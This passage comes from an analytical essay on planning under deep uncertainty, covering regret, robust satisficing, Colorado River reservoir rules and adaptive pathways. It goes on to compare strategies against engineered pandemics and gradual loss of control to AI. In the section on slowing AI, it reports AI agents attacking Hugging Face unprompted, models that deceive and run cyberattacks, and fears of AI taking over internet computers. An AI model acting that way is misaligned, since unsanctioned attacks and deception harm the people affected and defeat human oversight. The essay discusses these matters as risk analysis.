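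The government could instead set a minimum acceptable score. If the minimum is 40, entrenching fails in two futures and building for competition fails in one, while reserves pass in all four. Choosing the plan that is good enough in the most futures is called robust satisficing.

The advisers can also work backwards from expected value. Let p be the probability that present institutions last, and suppose the other three futures are equally likely. The expected scores are

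entrench: 90p + (80/3)(1 − p)

reserves: 70p + (160/3)(1 − p)

Entrenching is the better plan only if p is more than 4/7, or about 57%. An adviser who thinks the chance is 20% and one who thinks it is 50% can both support reserves without settling which of them is right.

The 57% threshold depends on treating the other three futures as equally likely. If collapse were the only alternative to lasting institutions, p would have to be more than 71% for entrenching to be better. If one power fixing values were the only alternative, entrenching would be better whatever p was, because it beats reserves in both futures.

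### The Colorado River

Water planners in the American West have used these methods on a large scale. The Colorado River supplies more than 40 million people and about 5.5 million acres of farmland, according to ColoradoBiz. The Bureau of Reclamation, the federal agency that manages the river's largest dams, needed new rules for operating Lake Powell and Lake Mead after 2026, and said it would choose them before 1 October 2026. Nobody knows how much water the river will carry by mid-century.

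RAND had helped with an earlier study of the basin, which tested combinations of measures in thousands of possible futures. *New Colorado River Basin Study Examines Tremendous Challenges* (Groves, Fischbach and Bloom, 2012) reports that saving water in cities and on farms and removing salt from groundwater were consistently effective. Other measures, such as desalinating seawater, could help in futures that required more investment.

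The work on the new rules was bigger. The draft report covered 1,200 futures and took around 150 people two and a half years (McNeece, *Civil Servants Arrange Buffet for #ColoradoRiver Negotiators*, 2026). No single way of projecting the river's flow is clearly the best, so the Bureau combined four into a "super ensemble" of 400 traces, each a possible sequence of future flows. The purpose was to identify conditions that could lead to bad results, without trying to predict the river's flow (Maven's Notebook, *A new lens on the Colorado River*, 2025). For the final report, modellers ran every set of rules on all 400 traces (Callihan, *Using RiverWare and Decision Making Under Deep Uncertainty Analyses*, 2026).

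The Bureau of Reclamation's *Approach to Hydrologic Uncertainty* (2026) distinguishes robustness analysis, which measures how well a set of rules meets its goals across the whole range of flows, from vulnerability analysis, which identifies the flows in which the rules are likely to fail. Suppose, hypothetically, that one set of rules keeps a reservoir above its target level in 300 of the 400 traces and another does so in 240. The first is more robust, at 75% against 60%. But the people who depend on the reservoir would also want to know whether the 100 traces in which the first set fails are all long droughts, because they could then watch for one.

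The Bureau of Reclamation avoided relying on a single set of assumed risks because it might have imposed needlessly expensive or austere rules if the future turned out better than assumed. Its final report, *Post-2026 Colorado River Reservoir Operations*, found several ways to balance the competing demands if conditions improve. In critically dry futures, however, even large and unprecedented cuts might not stabilise the amount of water in storage. No set of rules was safe in every future, and planners could easily have missed this if they had based their analysis on an average flow.

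Castle, Fleck and colleagues, a group of outside specialists, praised the analysis as novel. Aspen Journalism's *Colorado River experts say some management options don’t go far enough* (2026) reported complaints from others that some of the proposed cuts were too small and that the flow estimates didn't allow for future scarcity. If the second complaint is right, every success rate in the draft is too high, because a set of rules looks more robust when it is tested on fewer dry traces.

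### Deciding in advance when to change

All three plans in the table stay the same for 300 years, which is unrealistic. *How to think about an uncertain future*, an essay for people interested in longtermism, recommends preparing and adapting over predicting and then acting. Planners who use adaptive pathways turn this into a procedure. They choose a first action that keeps good options open, name signposts (observable signs that the plan is starting to fail), and decide in advance what to do if each one appears. Marjolijn Haasnoot and colleagues published a well-known version in 2013, called Dynamic Adaptive Policy Pathways.

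A coastal town might have a wall that will protect it until the sea has risen by 50 centimetres, after which it will need a barrier that takes 15 years to build. If the sea can't rise faster than 1 centimetre a year, the town can wait until the rise reaches 35 centimetres before starting work. If 2 centimetres a year is possible, it has to start at 20 centimetres. The town only needs to forecast the fastest rise it should prepare for, which is much less demanding than forecasting how fast the sea will actually rise.

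A sensitive signpost will cause false alarms, and the town may pay for a barrier it never needs, but an insensitive one may leave too little time to act. In politics, rivals also have good reasons to hide whatever the planners are trying to observe.

The government in the table could treat its reserves as the first stage of a pathway. It might track how many states could resist the strongest one, and commit to spending half the reserves on alliances if that number fell below five. This would probably improve on a fixed plan, but it has two weaknesses over long periods. The first is that adaptation only works before the damage becomes permanent. A signpost is useless if it appears after extinction or after one power has fixed everyone's values.

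The second is that somebody has to keep watching. If the government ended at the same rate as the empires in Ciliberti's database, it would have about a 60% chance of still existing after 150 years. Even if it did, its leaders could ignore a commitment made by people long dead, or spend the reserves on something else. An adaptive plan relies less on forecasts but more on institutions continuing to carry it out, so it still needs at least one pattern to persist.

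### What can change the answer

Rankings by regret depend, awkwardly, on which plans are on the list. Suppose a minister proposes a fourth plan, staking everything on competition, with scores of 20, 100, 10 and 10. Its maximum regret is 70, so nobody using this test would choose it. But its score of 100 is now the best in the second future, which raises the regret of reserves there to 45. Building for competition still has a maximum regret of 40, so it moves into first place, and the government would abandon its reserves because of a plan it had rejected.

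A fixed minimum score avoids this problem, because reserves still score at least 45 in every future, whatever other plans the minister suggests. Mogensen and Thorstad consider this a strong reason to define "good enough" by a fixed threshold, and they criticise RDM's usual practice of defining it by regret. Lempert and colleagues had defended regret by arguing that leaders don't want to look foolish later beside the alternatives they turned down. Leaders do feel this way, but that is a poor reason to let the presence of a bad plan change the choice between two better ones.

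Mogensen and Thorstad also point out that regret is a strange way to measure catastrophe. If the Earth became uninhabitable whatever anyone did, every plan would have zero regret, though most people would still call the outcome a catastrophe. A fixed threshold would correctly count every plan as a failure, but it would not help planners choose between them. Every plan may also fail in the critically dry futures on the Colorado, where a planner would still want to know which rules left the most water.

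The results also depend on the futures that people thought to include. For example, the table has no future in which a stronger neighbour seizes any reserves it can find, as Henry VIII seized the monasteries' land. Suppose the three plans score 60, 50 and 10 in that future. The maximum regret of reserves would rise to 50, and building for competition would win again. Reserves would also no longer meet the minimum score in every future.

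The choice of plan can also depend on how the futures are divided. With a minimum score of 50, no plan passes in every future, so the government might choose the one that passes in the most. Reserves pass in three of the four futures and entrenching in two. But an analyst could reasonably split "one power fixes values" into three futures, one for each power that might win. If the scores stayed the same, entrenching would pass in four of the six futures and reserves in only three, so the government would choose entrenching instead without having learned anything new about the world.

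Another problem is that the scores depend on a model. For the Colorado, modellers used a simulation of the river's dams and reservoirs that has long been central to planning there, and they can compare it with records of real flows. Nobody has a validated model of how institutions behave over centuries. One could hardly exist yet, because validating it would require several centuries of data that were not used to build it. Running an unvalidated model 100,000 times instead of 1,000 would explore its assumptions more thoroughly but would not make them more accurate.

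Lempert accepts that experts and decision-makers are sure to be surprised, and recommends using several kinds of model and continuing to learn. This should help when the models have different errors, but less when they share one, such as leaving out a technology nobody has imagined.

### Are planners choosing probabilities anyway?

A defender of expected value will say that these methods only hide the probabilities. Anyone who chooses reserves over entrenching acts as though present institutions have less than a 57% chance of lasting, at least if the other futures are equally likely. Anyone who counts the futures in which a plan succeeds gives each future equal weight. It would be more honest to state the weights, so that others can criticise them. On climate policy, the philosopher John Broome admits that the evidence doesn't determine the probabilities, but thinks people should make their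 best guesses and maximise expected value.

The example of the split future shows that this objection is right about counting. Exactly one of the futures will happen, so a measure of how much of the range a plan covers behaves just like a probability. Mogensen and Thorstad similarly think it is hard to evade the charge that such a measure brings in probabilities "via the back door."

Mogensen and Thorstad suggest that planners might avoid this problem by counting the probability assignments under which a policy does well, instead of the futures in which it does well. Suppose the evidence allows any value of p from 20% to 80%. A planner could prefer the policy whose expected score is good enough over the largest part of that range. Critics would again say that the planner is treating every value of p as equally likely and should use the average, 50%. The planner can reply that p has no true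 value, so it makes no sense to ask how likely each value is to be the true one. Mogensen and Thorstad aren't sure how persuasive this reply is, noting that people who work on deep uncertainty often describe the probabilities as "unknown", which suggests that a true value does exist.

When the government compared three plans by maximum regret, it chose reserves over building for competition, but it reversed that choice after adding a fourth plan. No single set of probabilities would justify both choices, so the government wasn't implicitly using expected value, though this is hardly a reason to prefer maximum regret.

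The best argument against relying on a single guess is that the guess may be wrong in a harmful direction. Suppose the government puts p at 60%. Entrenching then has an expected score of 64.7 and reserves have 63.3, so the government entrenches, expecting to gain 1.3 points. If a better reading of the evidence would have put p at 30%, the scores would have been 45.7 and 58.3, and entrenching would have been worse by 12.7 points. A defender of expected value could answer that a government so unsure of its estimate should have averaged over the possibilities before choosing. At an average of 45%, it would have kept the reserves. The two sides would then agree on the decision and disagree only about whether "45%" describes anything.

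Mogensen and Thorstad compare choosing a rule to choosing a voting system in which each reasonable set of odds is a voter. In one system, each voter backs only the plan with the highest expected score. In their example, 60% of voters want a carbon tax combined with a subsidy and 40% want the tax alone, so the combination wins. If someone then offers two versions of the combination and its supporters divide equally between them, the tax alone wins with 40%. Under approval voting, each voter backs every plan that is good enough, so most supporters of one version would back the other too. Robust satisficing with a fixed threshold works the same way.

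This is a good argument for satisficing over counting first places, but they admit that another voting system might be better than both. A threshold also loses information, because with a minimum of 40, a score of 39 counts the same as zero. They suggest that passing the threshold could be a requirement, and planners would then use other criteria to choose among the plans that pass.

Mogensen and Thorstad don't think experience can settle whether robust satisficing is a good way to choose between plans. The planning tools are only a few decades old, and the decisions they are meant to improve will play out over centuries. Researchers have studied how people use and perceive the tools today, but nobody can observe the long-run results. The case for robust satisficing therefore rests mainly on whether its principles seem reasonable, and Mogensen and Thorstad conclude that it deserves more clarification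 and assessment. Their endorsement is much weaker than the success of robust decision making (RDM) in water planning might suggest.

Some organisations largely do without probabilities. *How to think about an uncertain future* says that after the 2008 financial crisis, best practice in business risk management moved away from estimating how likely each disaster was. Managers assume that any of the risks could happen, and compare how much damage each would do with how exposed the firm is. They describe the worst case both without any preparations and with the planned ones, so that directors can see how much damage they are still accepting. This avoids long arguments over probability estimates that could be wrong by a factor of ten or more. But a firm that ignored likelihood completely would have to prepare for an alien invasion as carefully as for a bank run, so somebody must have used a rough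 sense of probability when choosing which risks to list.

### Planning when the date is unknown

When experts disagree about when something will happen, planners can still use probabilities by spreading them across a wide range of dates. In Forethought's *Broad Timelines*, Toby Ord argues that experts disagree so much about when AI will transform the world that people should have broad timelines rather than short or long ones. He means AI that could take over the world if its aims were wrong, and that is doubling the rate of scientific progress. His median is 2038, and his 80% interval runs from three years to a hundred.

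Quoting a single date hides this spread, even when the forecaster has stated it. Ord's example is Daniel Kokotajlo, a well-known forecaster with fairly short timelines. His estimates imply a 28% chance that transformative AI arrives during the current American presidential term, 35% for the next term, 13% for the one after, and 24% for later. A government that planned only for the most likely term would ignore 65% of the probability.

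Ord warns against two common responses to this uncertainty. One is to pick whichever credible date is most convenient, like a mayor who hears that a volcano has a 20% chance of erupting next year and carries on as usual. The other is to wait for the uncertainty to clear up, which will probably happen too late. In a later interview, Wiblin's *Toby Ord on where AGI timelines go wrong* (2026), he says that a town whose experts disagree about when its volcano will erupt needs an evacuation plan in case it erupts early, and should also start the slower work of building earthworks to divert the lava.

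Ord uses the same reasoning for people's careers. A book takes about five years to have much influence, and he thinks there is about a one in five chance that transformative AI arrives before then. That chance cuts the book's expected value by 20%, so writing it is still the better choice if, ignoring that risk, it would do more than 1.25 times as much good as work that has an immediate effect. He adds that immediate work on AI safety may have an extra advantage because so few people are doing it now.

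In the interview, Ord lists choosing the plan that minimises regret as a mistake. He seems to mean the unpleasant feeling of having wasted years on a project that AI made obsolete, but minimising regret in the formal sense can favour a slow project over a quick one. Suppose a quick project is worth 10 whenever AI arrives, and a slow one is worth 100 if AI arrives late and nothing if it arrives early. The slow project's maximum regret is 10 and the quick project's is 90, so a planner who minimised maximum regret would choose the slow one. Ord would too, as long as he thought the chance of a late arrival was above 10%.

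Ord also thinks a community can hedge without every member doing so. Some people can work on what is useful next year while others spend a decade building an institution, so the group's plan can be robust even though no individual's is. He thinks governments pay too little attention to early arrival, while people already working on AI risk may neglect projects that need five years or more.

Ord's approach works because it deals with a single event, for which many experts have published probability distributions that others can compare and combine. Nobody has published similar forecasts of which institutions will exist in 2326. For questions with more variables, some people want to use exploratory modelling, which means running a simulation many times under different assumptions to see how the results change.

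A 2026 proposal would do this for AI governance. It centres on a free simulation that policy institutes could adapt to their own needs and that generates tens of thousands of futures. The futures would combine factors such as a Chinese blockade of Taiwan, the survival or destruction of the chip factories there, and the stockpiles other governments had built beforehand. Analysts would test their policies on all the futures, find the groups in which a policy fails, and attach signposts and prepared responses to those groups.

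General software for this kind of analysis already exists, and the Bureau of Reclamation has shown that a large public body can carry it out. The AI governance model is only a proposal, and its writer knew of nobody building one. It would also be harder to trust than a model of a river. Engineers can measure how much water a reservoir holds, but modellers have no comparable measurement of how a government would respond to a blockade, so they would have to invent many of the rules.

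The proposal also acknowledges that if policy institutes all adapted the same simulation, they would tend to overlook the same futures, and more of them could be unprepared at once. At present, they make different plans for different reasons, so when one is unprepared, another may happen to be ready.

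## What strategies are proposed for threats to humanity?

People have proposed responding to threats to humanity by working with competition, changing what competition rewards, postponing permanent decisions, preparing to survive whatever happens, and slowing down AI. Each proposal relies on some pattern persisting and tends to fail when that pattern ends.

### Working with competition

A planner who expects competition to continue indefinitely could rely only on arrangements that competitors would maintain for their own benefit. For example, an office with filtered air loses fewer working days to flu, so its owner has a reason to keep the filters running even if nobody there thinks about pandemics. This strategy works only if competition keeps favoring such arrangements for long enough.

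In a RAND paper, *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance*, Jackson (2026) argues that coping well with AI accidents could be an advantage of this kind. He starts from the sociologist Charles Perrow's claim that in complicated, tightly connected systems, some accidents are inevitable whatever safety devices people install. If that is true of AI, the short race to build advanced systems leads into a long period in which each country gets the benefits and suffers the accidents.

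Suppose one country gets advanced AI two years before another. Both earn 100 units a year from it, but the first loses 40 to accidents and the second loses 20. The first country's net total is larger for the first eight years, and then the second country moves ahead and stays there.

This works for the futures Jackson has in mind, which lie between abundance and catastrophe, but it fails if the first country uses its two-year lead to dominate the other, or if a single accident is bad enough to end the race for everybody.

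A more radical version allows for the possibility that people will not stay in charge. If AI systems keep designing their own successors under competitive pressure, a goal that engineers give the first generation may not last through a hundred redesigns. Some people therefore suggest building AI systems that could compete successfully and whose success would be good even if they no longer followed the goals people gave them, much as parents hope their grown-up children will live well without obeying them.

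One candidate is a society of brain emulations, detailed computer copies of human brains. They would have human values and could copy themselves quickly, but the technology probably won't arrive before human-level AI. Human values also vary a lot, so if the first emulations were all copies of one selfish billionaire, being human wouldn't ensure that their values were good. Another candidate is an AI with only the morally important features of the brain, but nobody knows which features those are.

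One supporter of this approach guesses that a future run by AI systems that had simply evolved through competition would be 10% as good as one that people controlled. If people have a 30% chance of staying in control, and better design could raise that 10% to 40%, the future's expected value would rise from 37% to 58% of its value under human control. Raising the chance of keeping control from 30% to 53% would do as much good. If these guesses are roughly right, the idea deserves more attention than it gets.

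Work on good successors depends on early designs leaving lasting traces, as early animals did in the body plans of later ones. But designers would have no way of knowing which traces would last, and kindness, playfulness and consciousness could be the ones that competition wears away. The work could also make people more willing to give up control they could have kept.

### Changing what competition rewards

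Treaties are the most familiar way to stop rivals from doing things that harm them all. Assadi uses an example to explain why they are hard to make. If two countries agree that one has a 60% chance of winning a war, they could divide the disputed territory 60–40 and avoid fighting. But the favoured country would then be stronger and could demand more, so the weaker country may prefer to fight now.

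One way to enforce a treaty is for each country to deposit a large sum with a third party and lose it if it breaks the treaty. Jon Hovi and colleagues proposed this for climate agreements. The deposit deters cheating only while it is worth more than the gains from cheating, and it is hard to imagine a large enough deposit if cheating could bring control of the most powerful AI in the world.

A world government wouldn't need its members to trust each other, but it could become a tyranny. Assadi quotes the economist Bryan Caplan, who thinks a global totalitarian state might be unusually stable because its rulers would see no better-run country to make them doubt their system, and they could let the economy stagnate without falling behind anyone. Assadi suggests that agreements among many states may be more promising.

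He also warns that stopping competition may be intractable, measuring tractability by how much the best realistic effort would reduce the risk. If competition is powerful enough to make a bad future likely, it is probably powerful enough to defeat efforts to prevent one. For example, if competition is very strong, a great effort might lower the chance of a bad future from 90% to 88%. If competition is weak, the same effort might lower it from 20% to 10%, a reduction five times as large even though the initial risk is smaller.

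Carlsmith worries about the control this strategy would need. To hold back values that aim only at expansion, an authority might have to limit space settlement, reproduction, weapons and new technology, and forbid people from creating certain kinds of mind. Selection also takes place at many levels, and it isn't clear which the authority would have to stop. Carlsmith compares such an authority to Cronus, the Greek god who ate his children because of a prophecy that they would overthrow him. He adds that people who call for more central control tend to picture an ideal form of it and may get an incompetent one.

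Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, wants to change the conditions of competition without central control. In *d/acc* (2025), he argues for "defensive acceleration", which means speeding up technologies that protect people more than they help attackers and that don't concentrate power. He thinks free societies do best where defence is easy, and he expects that where attack is easy, people will fight until the strongest rules.

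He illustrates this with a story about a pandemic in 2042. Buildings filter their air, people carry pocket devices that detect the virus, and any modern hospital can make the vaccine from free instructions. About 60% of people follow the basic rules on masks and staying at home, and the disease disappears within two months.

Suppose each infected person would normally infect four others, and filters halve that to two. If 60% of people also avoid passing the disease on, each case leads to 0.8 new ones on average, and the outbreak shrinks. Without the filters, each case would lead to 1.6 new ones, and the outbreak would keep growing.

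Buterin also suggests making the owners of equipment legally liable if an AI system hijacks it to do catastrophic harm. Every laboratory and data centre would then have a financial reason to secure its machines. This would create a selection pressure against carelessness, though only as long as courts could enforce the liability.

Defensive acceleration assumes that people can tell defensive technologies from offensive ones, and that an advantage for defence will last once they have built it. Both assumptions are doubtful in biology, where equipment that lets any hospital make a vaccine might also help somebody make a pathogen. The strategy is also slow. The objection Buterin found most compelling came from AI safety researchers, who said the strategy would be fine if strong AI were 50 years away, but that strong AI could be three years away.

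### Postponing permanent choices

People who don't know what the future should be like could try to avoid settling it. Toby Ord set out the best-known plan of this kind in his 2020 book *The Precipice*. Humanity would first reach what he calls existential security, a state in which the risk of existential catastrophe is low and stays low. It would then have time for a "long reflection" on what kind of future is best, before doing anything irreversible.

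The hard part of existential security is keeping the risk low, because even a small constant risk makes a catastrophe almost certain over enough centuries. People therefore have to keep making the world safer, or reach a state where the remaining dangers fade by themselves.

Some choices are easy to recognise as permanent, such as publishing the genetic sequence of a dangerous virus. Countries can postpone others by agreement. Seven countries had claimed parts of Antarctica when the Antarctic Treaty of 1959 froze their claims without accepting or rejecting them, and the treaty has held for more than 60 years. But Antarctica is so expensive to exploit that nobody has given up much by waiting, which won't be true of every frontier.

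The main objection to delay is that it lets competition decide the outcome. If people who agree to wait hold nine-tenths of the world's power, and people who keep expanding hold one-tenth but increase it 2% a year faster, the second group will overtake the first in about 111 years. A reflection that lasts for centuries therefore needs a treaty or a government strong enough to restrain those who won't wait, which brings the dangers that Assadi and Carlsmith describe.

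The people carrying out a long reflection might also get worse at it. Assadi mentions Robin Hanson's observation that firms, legal systems and software seem to deteriorate with age. Competition normally replaces those that deteriorate, but the reflection would have to suppress much of that competition.

Even a well-run reflection might not produce agreement, though Assadi gives three reasons why it could. People who seem to have different values may really disagree about facts, which research could settle. There may be objective moral truths that careful thinkers would find. Or everyone's values might turn out to be similar once people had thought them through. None of these is certain, and if all three are wrong, people could still have the same disputes after the reflection, and have better weapons than before.

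I think the case for postponing is still strong for choices where waiting costs little. 

### Surviving what nobody foresaw

A store of grain is useful after a volcanic eruption, a nuclear war or a crop disease, so people can build one without knowing which will happen. The same is true of refuges, seed banks and scattered settlements. Variety helps too, because countries with different laws, suppliers and software are less likely to fail for the same reason at the same time.

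The world usually holds enough grain for about 30% of a year's consumption. If countries shared it, it would make up for a 10% shortfall for three years, but it would last less than four months if harvests failed completely.

For longer disasters, people would need other food. In *Cost-Effectiveness of Interventions for Alternate Food to Address Agricultural Catastrophes Globally* (2016), David Denkenberger and Joshua Pearce estimated the value of preparing for this. They used figures from earlier research for a disaster that cuts world food production by 10%, with a 1% annual chance and about 500 million expected deaths. They modelled what would happen if people planned, researched and developed foods made from stored plant matter, such as mushrooms grown on wood.

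Since many inputs were uncertain, they ran the model repeatedly with values drawn from wide ranges. Even at the top of the resulting range, saving a life cost only $400, about a tenth of the cost with bednets on the figures that Greaves and MacAskill used.

The estimate depends heavily on the figure of 500 million deaths. More than a third of the calories in the world's crops go to animals, so people could get through a 10% shortfall by eating some of that grain, as long as the poorest could afford it. If this reduced the deaths to 50 million, the upper estimate would rise to about $4,000 per life saved, which is no better than bednets. The estimate depends just as heavily on the chance of a disaster, and nobody has good data on that.

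Remote islands could serve as refuges in a pandemic, when distance may be more useful than food. In *The Prioritization of Island Nations as Refuges from Extreme Pandemics* (2020), Matt Boyd and Nick Wilson ranked 20 island nations using published data on their location, population, resources and society. Australia came first, closely followed by New Zealand and then Iceland, with the rest well behind. The ranking shows where preparations might do the most good, but it doesn't estimate any island's chance of survival. An island would also have to close its borders before the disease arrived, which would be difficult if people were infectious for weeks without symptoms.

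Someone has to maintain refuges and reserves through long periods when they look like a waste of money. The United States handed out about 85 million N95 masks from its national stockpile during the 2009 flu pandemic and had not replaced most of them when Covid arrived. Competition makes reserves even harder to maintain, because a company that keeps six months of spare parts has higher costs than one that keeps two weeks' worth, and may go out of business before a shortage occurs.

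Survivors would also have to rebuild. A refuge that saved 10,000 people would prevent immediate extinction, but they might not be able to restore a large civilisation, which no one has any experience of doing.

### Slowing AI down

One strategy is to delay a dangerous technology that is expected to arrive before the defences against it. Some people who build AI now support doing this. In September, the chief executive of Anthropic, one of the leading AI companies, called for a slowdown in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026).

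His reasons were that AI systems had begun to speed up the development of their successors, and that a swarm of agents belonging to the rival company OpenAI had attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, without being asked to. He worried that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm could take over computers across the whole internet.

His plan had three steps. Companies would give outside evaluators the same kind of access that employees have, companies in democracies would agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, and democratic governments would try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones. Anthropic committed to the first step.

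Amodei thinks a pause made little sense in 2023 because the models of that time were too simple for researchers to learn much from them about dangerous ones. He compares studying them to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. Current models can deceive and carry out cyberattacks, so researchers can learn from them, and he believes an extra year or two of this work would greatly reduce the risk. This is a better argument than a bare call for delay because he explains what people would do with the time.

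In November, Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) followed with principles for legislation and a list of Anthropic's own measures. The company postponed the main training of its next flagship model by at least six weeks, from November to January, and would extend the delay if it was unhappy with its progress on safety, according to UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026). Smaller-scale research continued and will make up for part of the delay.

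Six weeks is short. It would extend the 6 to 12 months Amodei mentioned by an eighth to a quarter, and only at one company.

The proposed legislation would do more. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026) lists its main parts, including risk assessments before training, independent tests with government power to block unsafe models, and a waiting period of 60 to 90 days before a company could use a powerful new model to develop its successor. Anthropic has already adopted a 14-day waiting period for itself, according to La Nación's *Dario Amodei, de Anthropic, vuelve a proponer frenar el ritmo*.

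A waiting period matters most when development is fast. If a company needs a year to build each model, waiting 90 days lengthens the cycle by about a quarter. If AI systems could build one in 30 days, the same wait would lengthen the cycle to 120 days and cut the number of new models from about twelve a year to three. If each model were 1.5 times as capable as the last, capability would then grow about 3.4-fold in a year instead of about 130-fold. The real effect would be smaller, because the company could keep using its older models during the wait.

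A few hours after Amodei's second essay, OpenAI's chief executive Sam Altman and president Greg Brockman proposed limiting how much smarter than people an AI system could be, and raising the limit as safety methods improved. According to the longer Chinese version of UA.News's article, companies would have to prove they had reliable safeguards for each level before moving up, and the first test would be whether people can see and understand what a model is doing. OpenAI did not say what role governments would play or what would happen to a company that broke the rules.

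Employees of leading AI companies have also been pressing for a slowdown. Some published an open letter on pacing frontier AI development, and the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic, accusing it and his former employer OpenAI of recklessly pursuing AI that improves itself.

By early December 2026, Anthropic was applying some of these measures to itself, but Amodei still described the legislation as an early outline. Nvidia's chief executive Jensen Huang, whose company sells the chips, disagreed that the industry needed to slow down. Competitors who agreed to slow down might also violate antitrust law, and OpenAI had asked members of Congress whether such an agreement would be legal. Critics have accused Anthropic of seeking rules that would protect it from smaller rivals.

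Others thought the proposals far too weak. Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders have a bill to ban AI that is too powerful for people to control. Amodei rejects a full stop as infeasible and undesirable, partly because authoritarian states might build the technology first. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, complains that Amodei asserts without argument that AI will turn out well if everyone does their job. The complaint is fair, because the case for slowing down rather than stopping depends on that claim.

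Buterin suggests a stronger measure that would let governments cut the world's available computing power by 90 to 99% for a year or two at a critical moment. Industrial AI chips would stop working unless three international bodies each approved them every week. The approval would cover every chip or none, so nobody could exempt a favoured company. However, any one of the three bodies could shut down all the chips by withholding approval, whether by mistake or as a threat.

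All these plans assume that rules written now will still fit the technology later. Buterin's example of how quickly this can fail is a 2024 Californian bill that covered AI models costing more than $100 million to train, on the assumption that the most powerful models would be expensive. Within months, the Chinese company DeepSeek had trained a leading model for a reported $6 million.

### Two threats compared

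An engineered pandemic and a gradual loss of control to competing AI systems are both serious possibilities, and they differ in ways that matter for planning. This is roughly what each strategy offers against them:

| Strategy | Engineered pandemic | Gradual loss of control to AI |
|---|---|---|
| Work with competition | Promote clean air and disease monitoring for their everyday benefits | Build AI systems that would be good successors |
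| Change what competition rewards | Restrict dangerous research and spread defensive tools | Agree on limits and make careless owners pay |
| Postpone permanent choices | Keep recipes for dangerous pathogens unpublished | Keep people able to run courts, armies and power grids |
| Prepare to survive | Prepare islands, masks and food | Keep some institutions independent of AI |
| Slow AI down | Delay models that could help design a pathogen | Gain time to learn how to check what AI systems want |

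A pandemic is a noticeable event that spreads in ways biologists understand and eventually ends, so survivors on an island could wait it out. Measures against pandemics can also be combined. If better screening, cleaner air and faster vaccines each independently halved the chance of a catastrophe, together they would cut it to an eighth of its original level.

A gradual loss of control might have no clear beginning, since each step could look sensible at the time. A refuge would be of little use because there would be no safe time to come out, and its inhabitants would depend on the goodwill of whoever controlled everything around them. Keeping some institutions independent of AI might preserve skills people would need later, but those institutions would face constant pressure to become more efficient.

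Competition also causes much of the problem here, so relying on it for the solution is risky. Slowing down and changing the rules look more useful to me than refuges or reserves. *Finding Common Ground in AGI Strategy Debates* (Predd, Baker and colleagues, 2026) similarly argues that people can keep meaningful control alongside AI only if competing powers are stable enough to build the institutions for it, which requires some form of global security arrangement.

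### Where the advice agrees and conflicts

Supporters of all five strategies could back some of the same measures. Monitoring sewage for new diseases helps those trying to stop a pandemic early and gives refuges time to close their doors. Outside evaluators placed in AI companies could check whether a company is keeping to a treaty, a waiting period or its own promises. Fixing security flaws would also support more than one strategy, and Anthropic says it has fixed more than 18,000 of its own. In most futures, a planner would have little reason to regret these measures, even if they proved unnecessary.

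The sharpest conflict is between central control and dispersal. Buterin wants hospitals everywhere to be able to make vaccines, while someone worried about engineered diseases might want as few people as possible to have such equipment. If 10,000 laboratories could make a dangerous pathogen, and each had a 1 in 100,000 chance of misusing this ability in a given year, the chance of at least one doing so that year would be about 9.5%. With 100 laboratories it would be 0.1%, but a single war or a corrupt government could then leave most of the world without vaccines.

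Which of these strategies is better depends on whether defence improves faster than attack, and the answer could differ between diseases. Planners might reasonably spread air filters and masks as widely as possible, since filters are hard to misuse, and restrict the equipment for making new viruses.

AI makes it harder to choose between spreading power and centralising it. If many groups have powerful AI systems, competition could push people out of one decision after another, but a single authority that controlled all the systems could make itself permanent. Buterin argues that the danger often comes from the central authority. He thinks militaries are the most likely cause of an AI catastrophe, and governments usually exempt their own militaries from safety rules.

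Shaping successors also conflicts with postponing permanent choices. Creating a population of independent minds is almost impossible to reverse, and even if people could switch them off later, doing so might be wrong. But if someone waits to be certain which minds are worth creating, a less careful developer may create some first.

Refuges and treaties also conflict. Inspectors need to see what everyone is doing, while a refuge is safest when it is far away and hard to enter. A distant settlement that could survive a world dictatorship could also build the weapons the treaty was meant to prevent.
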